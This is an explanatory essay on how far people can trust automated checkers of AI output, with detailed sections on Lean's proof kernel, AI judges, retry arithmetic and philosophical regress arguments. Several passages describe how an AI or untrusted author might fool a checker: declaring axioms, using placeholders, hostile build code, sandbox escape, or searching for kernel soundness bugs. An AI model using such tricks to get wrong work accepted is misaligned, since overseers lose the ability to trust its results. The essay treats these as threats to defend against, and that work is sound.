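# The regress of trust in automated verifiers, fact-checkers and proof kernels

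## What it means to trust a checker instead of an AI

A checker, or verifier, is a tool that accepts or rejects the output of something else. Programmers run test suites on code, mathematicians run proofs through software that examines every step, and AI developers have one model grade another's answers. Checkers matter more as AI systems produce work that the people who asked for it cannot judge. A person who accepts such work because a checker passed it is trusting the checker instead of the AI, and she needs a reason to trust the checker. If that reason is another tool, she needs a reason to trust that tool too. This is the regress of trust, and people disagree about whether and where it ends.

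On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released roughly 17 million lines of code, more than any human can digest, in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs that a machine can check. A day later the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, and the non-profit that develops Lean said in a joint statement that they had run the proof through several checkers and had "full confidence" in it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted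 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not yet decided whether to award the prize. It also reported the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands the proof.

A reader who believes the theorem on this evidence does so because some programs reported that it passed. She doesn't have to think that Claude is reliable, but she does have to believe several other things.

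### Finding and checking

A checker's acceptance can deserve more trust than the AI's own assurance because checking an answer often takes much less work, and much simpler machinery, than finding it. Factoring is the standard example, and *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, uses it. RSA-250, a 250-digit product of two large primes, is one of a set of public challenges for gauging the security of RSA encryption. *Factorization of RSA-250* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reports that finding the two primes took roughly 2,700 core-years, the work of one processor core running for 2,700 years. The announcement prints both primes. Each has 125 digits, so a person could check the answer by hand with 15,625 single-digit multiplications and many additions, and a laptop could do it in a tiny fraction of a second.

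Multiplying the factors gives the same result whoever found them and however they did it. When Eric Lu announced that he had factored a larger challenge number, RSA-260, Cook printed the number and its two factors in *New RSA number factored*. Cook didn't say how much computing the factorization took, but a reader can check Lu's claim without knowing that.

The P versus NP problem is a general version of this difference between finding and checking. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a paper on how language models produce and recognise facts, traces the difference to that problem and calls finding "provably harder" than checking for many problems. P versus NP doesn't support that claim, because it is still unsolved. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard either. The 2,700 core-years are what factoring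 took with the method Boudot and colleagues had, and somebody may find a faster one.

Some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. A claim that some odd diet is healthy takes years to test, though only seconds to make. Wei also notes that people can make checking easier by doing some work beforehand. For example, someone with an answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance, but anyone who trusts that marking is also trusting the key and whoever wrote it.

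### Four kinds of checker

Four kinds of checker come up most often with AI output. They differ in what they compare with what.

A *proof kernel* is the small part of a proof assistant that alone accepts or rejects proofs. It checks that each step of a fully written-out proof follows a fixed set of logical rules, and that the conclusion matches the statement the proof claims to establish. The software that searched for the proof can be unreliable, because the kernel still has to check the result. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a set of university course notes, describes the idea as "untrusted proof search over a tiny trusted base", and warns that this design does not guarantee soundness, because a faulty rule inside the base breaks it.

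A *test harness* runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of giving models many tries at a task, describes unit tests (tests of one small piece of code) as black-box checks that are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can pass wrong code or reject correct code. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example in which the task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. One AI-written program also turned decimal numbers into whole ones, but it passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers. A kernel can check more than tests can when somebody supplies a proof. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by Lean's chief architect, describes an AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean, got it through the test suite, and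 then proved the code correct for every possible input.

A *retrieval pipeline* searches for documents and gives them to an AI to base its answer on. Used as a checker, it compares a claim with passages of text. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that models made when they searched for an answer and when they checked a proposed one. For example, finding a video game that fits a list of clues can take a long search, but confirming the release year of a named game takes only a few queries. Most of the research tasks in the study took fewer tool calls to check than to solve, and the difference was larger for harder tasks. However, this kind of checker only compares a claim with text, and the text may be wrong.

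An *AI fact-checker* uses a language model to judge whether claims are true or whether evidence supports them. It compares each claim with the evidence provided or, if there is none, with whatever the model retained from training. *The Future of Facts* describes models as better at verifying facts than at producing them, plausibly because a verdict is a choice between two words, while an answer is a long string in which each step compounds the difficulty. This advantage helps with single claims, but it does not solve Wei's problem with the essay, which is the number of claims.

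### What an acceptance rests on

Somebody has to fix what the checker will count as right. This is the *specification*: the exact statement or property that the checker tests an output against. Work on certifying algorithms gives the idea a precise form. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, define these as algorithms that produce, with each output, a witness that the output is correct. In the notation of Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn, a specification has a precondition φ(x), which the input x should satisfy, and a postcondition ψ(x, y), which should hold between the input and the output y. The checker program receives x, y and a witness w, and tests whether a relation W(x, y, w) holds. An acceptance means something only if the following is true:

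for all x, y and w: if φ(x) and W(x, y, w), then ψ(x, y)

Take the claim that RSA-250 is not prime. The input is the number, the output is "not prime", the witness is the pair of factors, and W holds when both factors exceed 1 and their product is the number. Anyone can see that the implication is true. Even here the user relies on more than the implication. The program has to multiply correctly. The digits in the computer's memory have to stand for the number she had in mind, which is why Noschinski and colleagues treat the mapping from stored data to mathematical objects as a separate matter. And the postcondition has to be the thing she cared about. If she wanted to know that the two factors are themselves prime, multiplying them won't settle it. (Boudot and colleagues also print the factors of the numbers just above and below each prime, which help with a proof of that.)

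A checker's *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for its acceptance to be reliable. The term comes from computer security. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy. For a proof kernel, it includes the kernel's own code, the compiler that translated that code and the processor that runs it. The AI that wrote the proof is outside the trusted computing base, provided that nothing it wrote can interfere with the check. According to Mint, the Lean and Mathlib groups guarded against such interference by running their checks on an inert export of the Riemann proof, away from any malicious code in the original files.

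A *false acceptance* happens when a checker passes a wrong output, as the basic tests did with the program that mishandled decimals. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass.

The reader believes the theorem because a kernel accepted the proof. She may believe the kernel because experts have read its code, or because a second program agrees with it, but then she needs a reason to trust the experts or the second program. Hindustan Times raises the worry that having one computer check another's work is circular. It replies that several versions of Lean's kernel exist, in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. That may well be right, but it is itself a belief about how programmers make mistakes, so the regress continues. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether such chains of reasons can end.

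### How often an accepted output is wrong

Suppose an AI's output is wrong with probability p. The checker accepts wrong outputs at rate a and right ones at rate s. An output is then both wrong and accepted with probability pa, and both right and accepted with probability (1 − p)s, so

P(wrong | accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)s)

Suppose an AI's outputs are wrong 20% of the time (p = 0.2), and a checker accepts 5% of the wrong ones (a = 0.05) and 90% of the right ones (s = 0.9). Out of 1,000 outputs, 200 are wrong and 10 of those pass; 800 are right and 720 of those pass. The checker therefore reduces the error rate among the outputs the user accepts from 20% to about 1.4% (10 out of 730), but it also rejects 80 right answers.

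The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by a/s, here 1/18, whatever the initial odds. So the same checker gives very different assurance on different work. If the AI gets nine problems in ten wrong, a third of what this checker accepts is wrong.

AI judges can have a much worse ratio. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the published verdicts of eight language models on answers to competition mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. With p = 0.2, acceptance by such a judge lowers the chance of error from 20% to only about 12%. The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, and newer judges may do better.

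The rate a also depends on whose outputs are checked, so a checker's published error rate means little without that information. On one set of programming problems with fixed tests, Iyengar found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Using the same problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass are more often wrong when they come from weaker models. These findings can both be true because Iyengar measured a, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on p. With Iyengar's values of a, s = 1, and round figures of p = 0.9 for the weak model and p = 0.1 for the strong one, the formula gives the share of passing programs that are wrong as about 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one.

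### What repeated attempts do

So far we have assumed that the user sees the AI's first answer. Many systems instead generate answers until the checker accepts one, and show the user only that one. Suppose the AI cannot solve a problem but gets up to fifty attempts, and each wrong answer has an independent 5% chance of being accepted. The chance that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. When that happens, the user sees one accepted answer, just as she would if the AI had tried only once and passed.

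How much retrying raises the 1.4% error rate depends on how the AI's mistakes are spread across problems. If every attempt at every problem had the same 20% chance of being wrong, retrying would not raise it. Iyengar proves that, when attempts at a given problem are independent, making more of them raises the chance that something passes but doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are right. But suppose the AI always solves 80 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 20. With one attempt each, 72 right answers and 1 wrong answer pass on average, which gives the same 1.4% error rate. With up to fifty attempts each, practically all 80 right answers pass, and so do about 18 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted answers is then roughly 19%, compared with 20% if there were no checker.

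Real systems show a good deal of this concentration. In Iyengar's data, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves mathematics problems 27% of the time on average, but almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Stroebl and colleagues found that on programming tasks, the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks dropped out early and the hard ones remained. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), on training models for mathematical reasoning, similarly derives that for problems where an acceptance comes only after many attempts, the expected chance that the accepted answer is wrong grows with the number of attempts it took. A user therefore needs to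 know how many attempts were made as well as that the answer passed.

A checker's false acceptances can also accumulate. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, considers a system that stores what its checker accepts and learns from the store. If the false-acceptance rate stays fixed, invalid results can enter the store faster than new genuine ones, and the system then reproduces them.

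The 92% calculation assumes for convenience that attempts are independent. An AI that submits the same wrong answer fifty times, to a checker that treats it the same way each time, gains nothing from the last forty-nine. An AI that reads why the checker rejected its work and adjusts may need far fewer than fifty attempts. A measured error rate is an average over mistakes that were not selected for their chance of passing, so it can understate the risk when an AI searches for outputs the checker will accept. The risk then depends on whether the checker would accept any wrong output, and how hard such an output is to find. If a is truly zero, even fifty million attempts will not get a wrong answer accepted, which explains much of the appeal of proof kernels. Stroebl and colleagues assume that proof checkers never pass a wrong proof. That is reasonable for their purpose, but whether it is true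 depends on the particular software.

### Where the views part

People can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about where the regress stops. Some would stop it at a program short enough for a person to read and understand. Others answer that reading is one more fallible check. One can also set the regress aside and ask only whether the remaining error is small enough for the use at hand.

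Much of the disagreement is about search. According to Wei's "verifier's law," the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. If so, the most convenient checkers are also the ones that AI systems get the most practice at passing. Whether a given checker stays reliable under that practice is an empirical question.

Adding checkers helps to the extent that they fail on different outputs. In Iyengar's mathematics data, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, at most about 15% would have done so. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory done with AI, describes the same danger when one model proposes results and another attacks them. It notes that a flawed lemma goes undetected if both models accept it, and that a verifier's failure to break a claim does not certify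 it.

Finally, a checker can work correctly but check the wrong claim. In the Riemann case, International Business Times reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Someone who can read both the formal statement and the mathematics has to judge whether Mathlib's version matches the hypothesis that mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1859.

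## The view that trust can rest on a small proof kernel

Some of the people who built early proof assistants decades ago thought they could stop the regress of trust. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, argues that a chain of tools checking tools can end only if the last one has "a basic simplicity". He credits the idea to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who conceived Automath in 1968. Geuvers and Nederpelt's *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (2022) describes Automath as the first working theorem prover. De Bruijn wanted a proof checker small enough for a person to verify its code easily by hand.

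The *de Bruijn criterion*, as Barendregt named it in 1997, covers the proof as well as the checker, because a small checker is no help if nobody can get the proof. In a passage that pqnelson quotes in an online note, Barendregt asks for proofs to be public, in a form that a reasonably simple program can check. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, sees the main attraction as allowing someone who completely distrusts the supplied proof to write the checker herself, so that she has to trust only her own program and the logic. Paulson created the proof assistant Isabelle, which works differently, as we will see.

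Small checkers are possible because logic has few rules. Barendregt remarks that a logician can write down one of the standard formal systems from memory in a couple of pages. A proof may have millions of steps, but each applies one of those rules.

Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) explains why this might entitle a person to believe a theorem. Suppose someone gives you files that they say prove Fermat's last theorem. A machine can check whether the files contain a correct derivation in a given logic, but a person has to check that the derived formula is Fermat's last theorem. She can do this by studying the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, without reading the rest of the proof. To justify trusting the machine's check, Pollack recommends reading the checker. The proof may be far too long to understand, but a program that only tests each step against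 a rule is short, and a person who understands it has a reason to believe any derivation it accepts. The regress then ends as it does in ordinary mathematics, when someone has read and understood an argument.

Pollack claims no certainty for this. Everyone has believed a proof and later found a mistake in it, and he wants only to make believing a machine-checked proof no more problematic than believing one in a journal. He admits that he doesn't quite manage it. The checker runs on a physical machine, so believing its result requires believing some facts about hardware. He thinks a person reading a proof on paper doesn't depend on such facts. In practice he worries more about bugs in the checker's own code, because they remain when users rerun a proof on different processors and compilers.

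### How a kernel checks a proof

In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type and a proof is a term. Programmers use types to describe what kind of value an expression has. For example, the term 7 has the type "whole number". Lean extends this to logic, so "A and B" is also a type, and the terms of that type are the proofs of "A and B". To check a proof, the kernel computes the type of the term and compares it with the statement.

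The language of terms is small. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) gives a simplified version of Lean's with six kinds of expression: variables, constants, universes (the types of types), functions, applications of a function to an argument, and "for all" types, which include "if … then" as a special case. Each kind has a rule for computing its type. For applications, if f has type ∀x : α. β and a has type α, then f a has type β with a substituted for x.

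Take the statement that if A and B hold, then B and A hold:

A ∧ B → B ∧ A

A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. We need three constants to write this one. Given a proof of P ∧ Q, *left* returns a proof of P and *right* returns a proof of Q. Given a proof of P and a proof of Q, *pair* returns a proof of P ∧ Q. Here is a candidate:

fun (h : A ∧ B) ↦ pair (right h) (left h)

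The kernel computes its type from the inside out:

1. h has type A ∧ B, because the function declares its input that way.
2. right h has type B.
3. left h has type A.
4. pair (right h) (left h) has type B ∧ A.
5. The whole function has type A ∧ B → B ∧ A.

This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

Now suppose an AI forgets to swap the two halves and submits this instead:

fun (h : A ∧ B) ↦ pair (left h) (right h)

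The same rules give it the type A ∧ B → A ∧ B, so it is a valid proof, but of a different statement. The kernel compares A ∧ B with the B ∧ A in the intended statement, finds A where B should be, and rejects the proof. The two are logically equivalent, but the proof was supposed to establish that, and the kernel has no rule for treating them as interchangeable. Some other wrong terms fail before the comparison because they have no type. In *right (left h)*, for instance, *left h* is a proof of A, but *right* needs a proof of a conjunction.

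Real kernels are more complicated than this, largely because they have to compare types. Lean treats two types as the same if computation turns one into the other, so a proof about 2 + 2 also serves as a proof about 4, and the kernel has to do the computation. Carneiro reports that Lean's developers added several features to the current kernel for speed, including arithmetic on very large numbers, and that these features introduced some soundness bugs (faults that let a kernel accept a proof of a false statement).

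Kernels also differ in size. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) puts the kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant used for large mathematical proofs, at about 400 lines of code. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's at about 5,000 lines of C++. At fifty lines to a page, that is eight pages for HOL Light and a hundred for Lean. A patient specialist could read either, but most people who rely on Lean will not read its kernel first and are trusting those who did.

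*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), which reports a large proof about sphere packing done mainly in HOL Light, calls a formal proof in that system more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than one that has only been peer reviewed. This is an expert judgement, not a measurement, though peer review isn't a very demanding standard. Barendregt cites an estimate that a third of mathematical proofs contain real errors, most of which mathematicians can repair.

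### Theorems without stored proofs

HOL Light's kernel follows the LCF architecture, a design by the British computer scientist Robin Milner named after his proof checker, and doesn't check finished proof terms. Milner's first version of the checker, at Stanford in 1972, kept every proof in memory. Large proofs could fill that memory, which Gordon (2015) notes in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* was only about a megabyte. The successor Milner built at Edinburgh carried out the steps of a proof and then discarded them. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out earlier parts of a proof to make room for later ones.

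If the proof is gone, what reason is there to believe the theorem? Milner made "theorem" a special type in the programming language itself. The only way to create a value of this type is to call one of a few trusted functions, each of which applies an axiom or a rule of inference. The language's type checker rejects any program that tries to create one in another way. In a system of this kind, the proof about A and B is a series of calls to trusted functions, each of which returns a theorem (the sign ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows from what stands on its left):

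1. Assume A ∧ B: A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B
2. Take the right half of line 1: A ∧ B ⊢ B
3. Take the left half of line 1: A ∧ B ⊢ A
4. Join lines 2 and 3: A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A
5. Turn the assumption into a condition: ⊢ A ∧ B → B ∧ A

The system can then discard the first four lines. A program that failed to swap the halves would end with ⊢ A ∧ B → A ∧ B, which is true but isn't what the user wanted, and the program could not relabel it. Gordon quotes Milner's remark that users may write proof-finding programs "with great freedom", even invalid ones, and still produce only theorems.

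The two designs differ in what they offer someone who doubts a result. An LCF system, as Paulson says, gives her no certificate to check independently, so she must trust the kernel that checked the proof or rerun the whole proof. Lean and Rocq produce a proof term, which she can check on another computer with another program. But proof terms take up storage, and Paulson, who prefers the LCF approach, points out that proofs have grown as fast as computers and that it is still easy to run out of memory.

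He also thinks that neither design will satisfy a mathematician who distrusts computers, to whom an independent checker is still "a great heap of computer code". Such a mathematician wants a formal proof that she can follow herself, with the intermediate claims written out. A reader who follows the argument may also notice a wrong definition when the steps don't go as she expects. Writing out the intermediate claims is good advice for proofs that people write, but it helps much less with the 17 million lines that Alpöge released, where a person would have to rely on the kernel for nearly everything but the statement.

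### What stays outside the kernel

Hardly anyone writes proof terms by hand. Users of Lean write *tactics*, commands that run programs to find the pieces of a proof, and they increasingly ask an AI to write the tactics. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis* estimates that Lean's tactic framework, its elaborator (which translates what users write into terms) and the Mathlib library total millions of lines. All of this code can contain bugs, but, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out, the kernel will reject any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. It will also reject an AI's invalid proofs, whether the AI is careless or trying to deceive, provided the kernel's false acceptance rate is zero.

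There is some evidence that trusting the search software instead lets errors in. Barendregt describes a project to verify the control system of driverless metro trains in Paris, which required proofs of about 25,000 propositions. The engineers added inference rules to their theorem prover to make it more powerful. Where nobody took special care, between 2% and 5% of the added rules were flawed and led to incorrect statements. A kernel would have required each use of an added rule to produce a proof from the basic rules, and the flawed rules would have failed this check.

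Trusting a proof kernel can greatly reduce how much a person has to read. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) verifies GPU kernels, which are programs for graphics processors and are unrelated to proof kernels. It has 34,034 lines of proofs and 2,629 lines of definitions that model the processor's behavior. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proofs but still has to read the theorem statements and the definitions behind them, because if the model were wrong, the theorems would not apply to the real processor.

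Appel, Michael and colleagues, in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, apply the same division of labour to computer security. In *proof-carrying code*, a program comes with a proof that it has certain properties, such as being safe to run. The recipient doesn't have to know who wrote the program, but she does have to trust the logic, the definition of safety and the proof checker. The researchers built a minimal checker to limit how much she has to trust.

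### What widens the trusted base

A kernel checks that a theorem follows from the current axioms, and anyone can declare a new axiom. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, since the hypothesis follows from itself. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which the system records as an axiom.

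The command `#print axioms` exposes both tricks by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain no axioms other than three standard ones. *propext* treats two statements as equal if they imply each other. *Classical.choice* picks an element from any type that has one. *Quot.sound* lets related things be treated as the same, as 1 and 13 hours are on a 12-hour clock. *Formalizing PTX in Lean* reports running this command on every theorem.

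Even if the kernel is correct, a user also relies on the logic itself being sound. Carneiro had earlier shown that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent if a certain extension of standard set theory is, but he says this argument no longer applies directly, because Lean 4 added features to the logic. Few mathematicians worry about this.

Some options add a good deal of software to the trusted base. A proof may depend on a long calculation, which the kernel can do only slowly. With the `native_decide` option, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. The user then has to trust the compiler and every library annotation that replaces a definition with a faster program. External checkers can't redo the calculation because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Mathlib bans the option. The Lean Language Reference describes it as generally trustworthy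 inside well-tested tactics, but warns that unrestricted use can create invalid proofs wherever the compiled program and the kernel would give different answers.

A careful author discloses when a proof also depends on the compiler. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), which verifies a protection for cryptographic hardware, lists the kernel as the only trusted component for its core theorems and adds the native compiler for one case. Readers can also check for this dependence in a proof's list of axioms. Up to Lean 4.28, every such proof listed a single axiom called *Lean.trustCompiler*. Since version 4.29, each compiled calculation has been listed as a separate axiom.

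### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

In 2022 Paulson imagined a contractor who cuts corners in verifying an operating system, then delivers it as verified and hides the problem by tampering with the way the proof assistant displays formulas. He thought that designing proof assistants against such people "smacks of paranoia". Lean's developers now do this routinely. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest authors, who make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to trick the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

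The code around the kernel is more of a worry than the kernel itself. A Lean file is a program, and building it runs whatever code its author put there. That code could add theorems that the kernel never checked, change the meaning of the notation in the statement, or take over the user's computer. If the author is honest, a tick in the editor and a look at the axioms are enough. A tool called lean4checker replays stored proofs through the kernel and catches simple attacks, but it assumes that the stored files are well formed, and an attacker can supply malformed ones.

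Rute (2025), on Lean's discussion forum, called for something that people could reasonably use on AI-generated proofs and on proofs submitted for a bounty. He wanted failures in it to alarm people as much as a bug in the kernel. The organisation behind Lean has since built such a tool with feedback from the team behind the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematics problems. Lean's *Comparator* describes how it works:

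1. The user writes the theorem in a "challenge" file of her own, with `sorry` where the proof should go, and lists the axioms she will allow. The untrusted author supplies a "solution" file containing the same theorem with a proof.
2. The tool builds the challenge in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program can write to only a few places, and exports the result in a plain format.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way, so that any hostile code runs inside the sandbox.
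4. It compares the two exports and confirms that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both. A solution that quietly redefined "prime number" would fail here.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms on the user's list.
6. It replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, also through nanoda, a checker that another developer wrote independently in a different programming language.

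The exported proof is inert data, like the export of the Riemann proof that the Lean and Mathlib groups checked, so the author's code cannot run in the last step.

If all this succeeds, the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses no unlisted axioms and has passed the kernel. The guarantee depends on several assumptions, which the tool's description and the Lean Language Reference list between them:

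- Lean's logic is sound.
- Lean's kernel is correct or, if the user also runs nanoda, at least one of the two is.
- The tool itself connects the pieces correctly.
- The sandbox works on the user's system and the solution cannot escape from it. This brings in the operating system and the hardware.
- The files that the challenge imports, and the settings for building the project, are under the user's control or come from people she trusts.
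- She has not already compiled the solution or another hostile file, which might have altered her challenge, and she isn't running the tool with administrator rights.
- The challenge file says what she thinks it says.

The assumption about the sandbox matters in practice, because the recommended command includes a workaround for a known weakness in the sandboxing software. The developers expect Linux 7.1 to fix this weakness. A user can do without the sandbox if she gets the solution already built, in a way that doesn't expose her own computer.

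The procedure has a gap when the author gets to fill in part of the statement. In an example from the tool's description, a user who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true might ask for a statement S and a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when S does, expecting S to be "true" or "false". An author can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as S, which makes the proof trivial, and every check passes. The developers require a further check for such challenges, possibly by a person.

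The regress does not quite end at the kernel's 5,000 lines of C++, because someone who follows the best available procedure also relies on an exporter, a sandbox, an operating system and her own reading of the theorem. Most of these are the same for every proof, however, which supports the defenders' other main argument.

### One kernel for every proof

An AI's output is new each time, so a person who carefully checks one answer has to start again with the next. Work spent checking a kernel accumulates, because everyone who uses the proof assistant depends on the same few thousand lines of code. Fixing a fault in those lines improves the check on every later proof.

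Pollack made this argument in 1997. If mathematicians settled on a few logics, he suggested, they would need only a few simple checkers, which experts could referee and which would earn more trust through use. He was answering a 1979 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who held that mathematicians come to trust a proof gradually, through discussion and use, while a machine-checked proof leaves them only blind faith or disbelief. Pollack agreed that trust grows this way, but replied that people can discuss, test and reuse a checker too.

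He also recalled a remark by J Moore, a co-author of the early theorem prover NQTHM, that for years its code was longer than all the proofs it had ever checked. A doubter would have done better to read the proofs. Lean's kernel, by contrast, is much shorter than the proofs it checks. If the kernel has 5,000 lines, as estimated, the files Alpöge released for the Riemann hypothesis alone are about 3,400 times as long.

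A shared kernel also lets strangers build on one another's work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying that mathematicians like being able to work with people they have never met. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collaboration in which volunteers set out to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. The answers came from many people and from several kinds of automated provers. Earlier online collaborations had relied on moderators to review submissions, which would have been hopeless at this scale. This project asked for contributions in Lean instead, so it didn't matter who or what had produced a proof as long as Lean accepted it.

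After someone repairs a kernel, users can quickly recheck old proofs. No one could reread Mathlib in a year, but according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, the official kernel checks all of it in about 34 minutes.

Relying on a large solver means trusting much more code than a small proof kernel contains. Z3, which de Moura co-wrote before he started Lean, decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. Engineers use it to show that no input can make a design fail, and anyone who accepts that result is trusting the software that did the search. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* puts Z3 and CVC5, a similar solver, at hundreds of thousands of lines each, and notes that nobody has formally verified either. In earlier work on the same hardware problem, the two solvers agreed on all 363 queries, but those queries covered only one setting of one parameter.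 The Lean version proves the core result for every setting, and trust in that proof rests on the kernel that checks it. Solvers can still do the searching if they produce a proof that the kernel can check.

The value of the accumulated scrutiny depends on its kind. The official kernel rejects all 97 bad proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena test suite, but the suite contains only mistakes that somebody has thought of. Carneiro observes that soundness bugs are rare and tend to be in places nobody tested, because the developer never considered that the error could occur. Millions of proofs written in good faith can pass through a kernel without triggering such a bug, but an AI searching for anything the kernel will accept might find it.

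## The view that no checker ends the regress

A sceptic can object that someone who reads a short kernel and then trusts it has stopped asking for reasons when she could always have asked for one more. The ancient sceptics had a general argument of this kind, now called Agrippa's trilemma, which Sextus Empiricus recorded in about 200 CE. If we ask someone for the reason behind a belief, and keep asking for the reason behind each reason, she either never runs out of reasons, returns to one she has already given, or stops at something for which she has no reason.

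A reader's reasons for trusting a checker can go in a circle, continue forever or stop at an assumption. Suppose she believes the Riemann proof because one program accepted it, trusts that program because a second agrees with it, and trusts the second because it agrees with the first. She is arguing in a circle. If she instead tests each program with a new one, she never finishes. If she reads the kernel's code herself, as Pollack recommended, she stops at the assumption that she would have noticed a fault.

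Philosophers have defended all three outcomes. Foundationalists think that some beliefs need no further reason, coherentists think that beliefs can support one another, and infinitists accept an endless series of reasons. Nobody has to settle this dispute before using a checker, because the trilemma applies equally to every belief, including trust in a referee who reads a proof line by line or in the AI's own word. It may show that certainty is impossible, but it doesn't help anyone choose between trusting a kernel and trusting an AI. That choice depends on how likely each is to be wrong.

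### Hume's argument from repeated doubt

David Hume's version of the regress concerns how likely we are to be wrong. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Book 1, Part 4, Section 1, he accepts that the rules of mathematics are certain, but points out that the people who apply them make mistakes. So a person should believe her result only as firmly as she trusts her reliability at that kind of work. But her estimate of her reliability is also fallible, which adds a new doubt, and her estimate of how well she made that estimate adds another. Hume argues that each doubt removes some of the remaining confidence and that, since the doubts never end, none will be left.

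Hume didn't expect anyone to lose all belief this way. Nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, he wrote, and he took this as a sign that belief doesn't come from reasoning alone. He also knew that a good procedure can be more reliable than the person following it, and gave the example of merchants, who set out their accounts in a way that guards against the accountant's mistakes.

His conclusion doesn't follow from an endless series of doubts. Let d₁ be the chance that the reader's first judgement is wrong, d₂ the chance that her judgement of that judgement is wrong, and so on. The chance that at least one of them is wrong can't be more than the sum of the separate chances, so

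P(every judgement is right) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …)

If the doubts are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, each half the one before, the sum never exceeds 2%. She can go on doubting forever and remain at least 98% confident that she has made no mistake anywhere in the series. (If the mistakes are independent, the exact cost is 1.99%.)

Hume is right that her confidence falls to nothing if the doubts stay the same size. If each is 1% and they are independent, she loses half of her confidence after 69 rounds and more than 99% of it after 500. Her confidence also falls to nothing if the doubts shrink too slowly. If they are 1%, then a half of 1%, a third of 1%, a quarter of 1% and so on, it takes about 10^30 rounds to lose the first half.

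The reply therefore assumes that the doubts shrink fast enough, and the reader needs a reason to believe they do. Perhaps she is less worried about the compiler than about the kernel, and less still about the processor. But if she also thinks there is a 5% chance that she has misread the theorem, that doubt stays at 5% however many programs she runs. Hume could also ask how sure she is that her doubts shrink fast enough. She can add this as another small doubt, but she can't prove that it is small without starting the series again. So the reply shows that an endless series of doubts is compatible with high confidence, but whether anyone's doubts about a real checker shrink fast enough depends on facts about software, machines and people.

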